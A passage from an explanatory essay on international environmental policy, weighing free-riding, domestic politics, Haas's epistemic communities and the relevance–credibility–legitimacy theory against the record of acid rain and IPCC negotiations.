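Another explanation is that each country would like the others to pay. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers 1% of the damage gains only $2, so it loses $48 by acting alone, even if it accepts all these estimates. The problem is weaker for sulphur because much of it falls in the country that emits it or on a few neighbours. Free-riding can explain why countries generally do too little, but not why some do much more than others.

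Domestic politics explains policy changes that exposure to climate change and the science cannot. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. The party in power changed over those years, while the country's exposure and the science did not reverse. In January 2026 the Trump administration also announced that it would leave the IPCC, so government acceptance of the panel is less secure than decades of unanimous approvals suggested.

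A more sceptical explanation is that governments' acceptance of IPCC summaries never meant much. Approving a summary commits a government to nothing, and the IPCC avoids recommending policies, so a minister can agree to the text for diplomatic reasons and then ignore it. However, the long arguments over wording suggest that governments expect the text to matter, at least in negotiations. These explanations can all be partly true, even if governments agree about the physics, so another report on the physics would probably not bring their policies much closer together.

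### Haas on expert networks

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas offered a more hopeful theory of what experts can do. He described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. In his account, leaders turn to these experts when they are unsure about a problem. The experts define the problem and take jobs in ministries and international bodies. If they do so in several countries at once, those countries' policies become more alike.

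Haas's main example was pollution in the Mediterranean, where governments that gave marine scientists a role in their administrations came to support stronger controls. Officials and scientists in the acid rain negotiations formed a similar network and met for years. Sliggers and Kakebeeke's book credits much of the convention's success to senior officials with "shared perceptions of the challenges".

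The main criticism of Haas is that he may have cause and effect the wrong way round. A government may appoint experts who agree with what it already wants to do, or appoint none if it doesn't want to act. Wettestad notes that national costs and benefits have been a powerful guide to governments' negotiating positions on acid rain. But evidence can also change what a government believes its interests are. According to Sliggers and Kakebeeke, political resistance to binding cuts weakened once governments realised that nearly all of them were suffering damage. Experts influenced acid rain policy by showing governments that they had something to lose, which is a more limited power than Haas described.

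### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

In case studies published from 2002 onwards, David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues found that an assessment is more likely to influence decisions if its users see it as relevant to a choice they face, scientifically credible, and legitimate, meaning that its producers treated different interests and views fairly. Users may judge the same assessment differently, and improving one of these qualities can damage another.

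RAINS was relevant because it answered the negotiators' question, credible because it rested on measurements they had come to accept, and legitimate because it used data from their own countries. Line-by-line approval makes the IPCC's summaries more legitimate to governments but can make them less relevant, as it did when governments removed the emissions figures in Berlin. RAINS may also lose some of its advantages. *European air pollution assessments* asks whether the convention's shared science can stay credible and legitimate now that the EU also makes air pollution policy.

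The theory's main weakness is that it is hard to test. Researchers often ask users whether an assessment was credible only after the users have acted on it, and such recollections are unreliable. A fair test would also include assessments that users ignored. The theory also concerns how users perceive an assessment, which can differ from how good it is. If Patt is right, critical loads influenced the sulphur talks partly because negotiators thought the loads were less political than they were.
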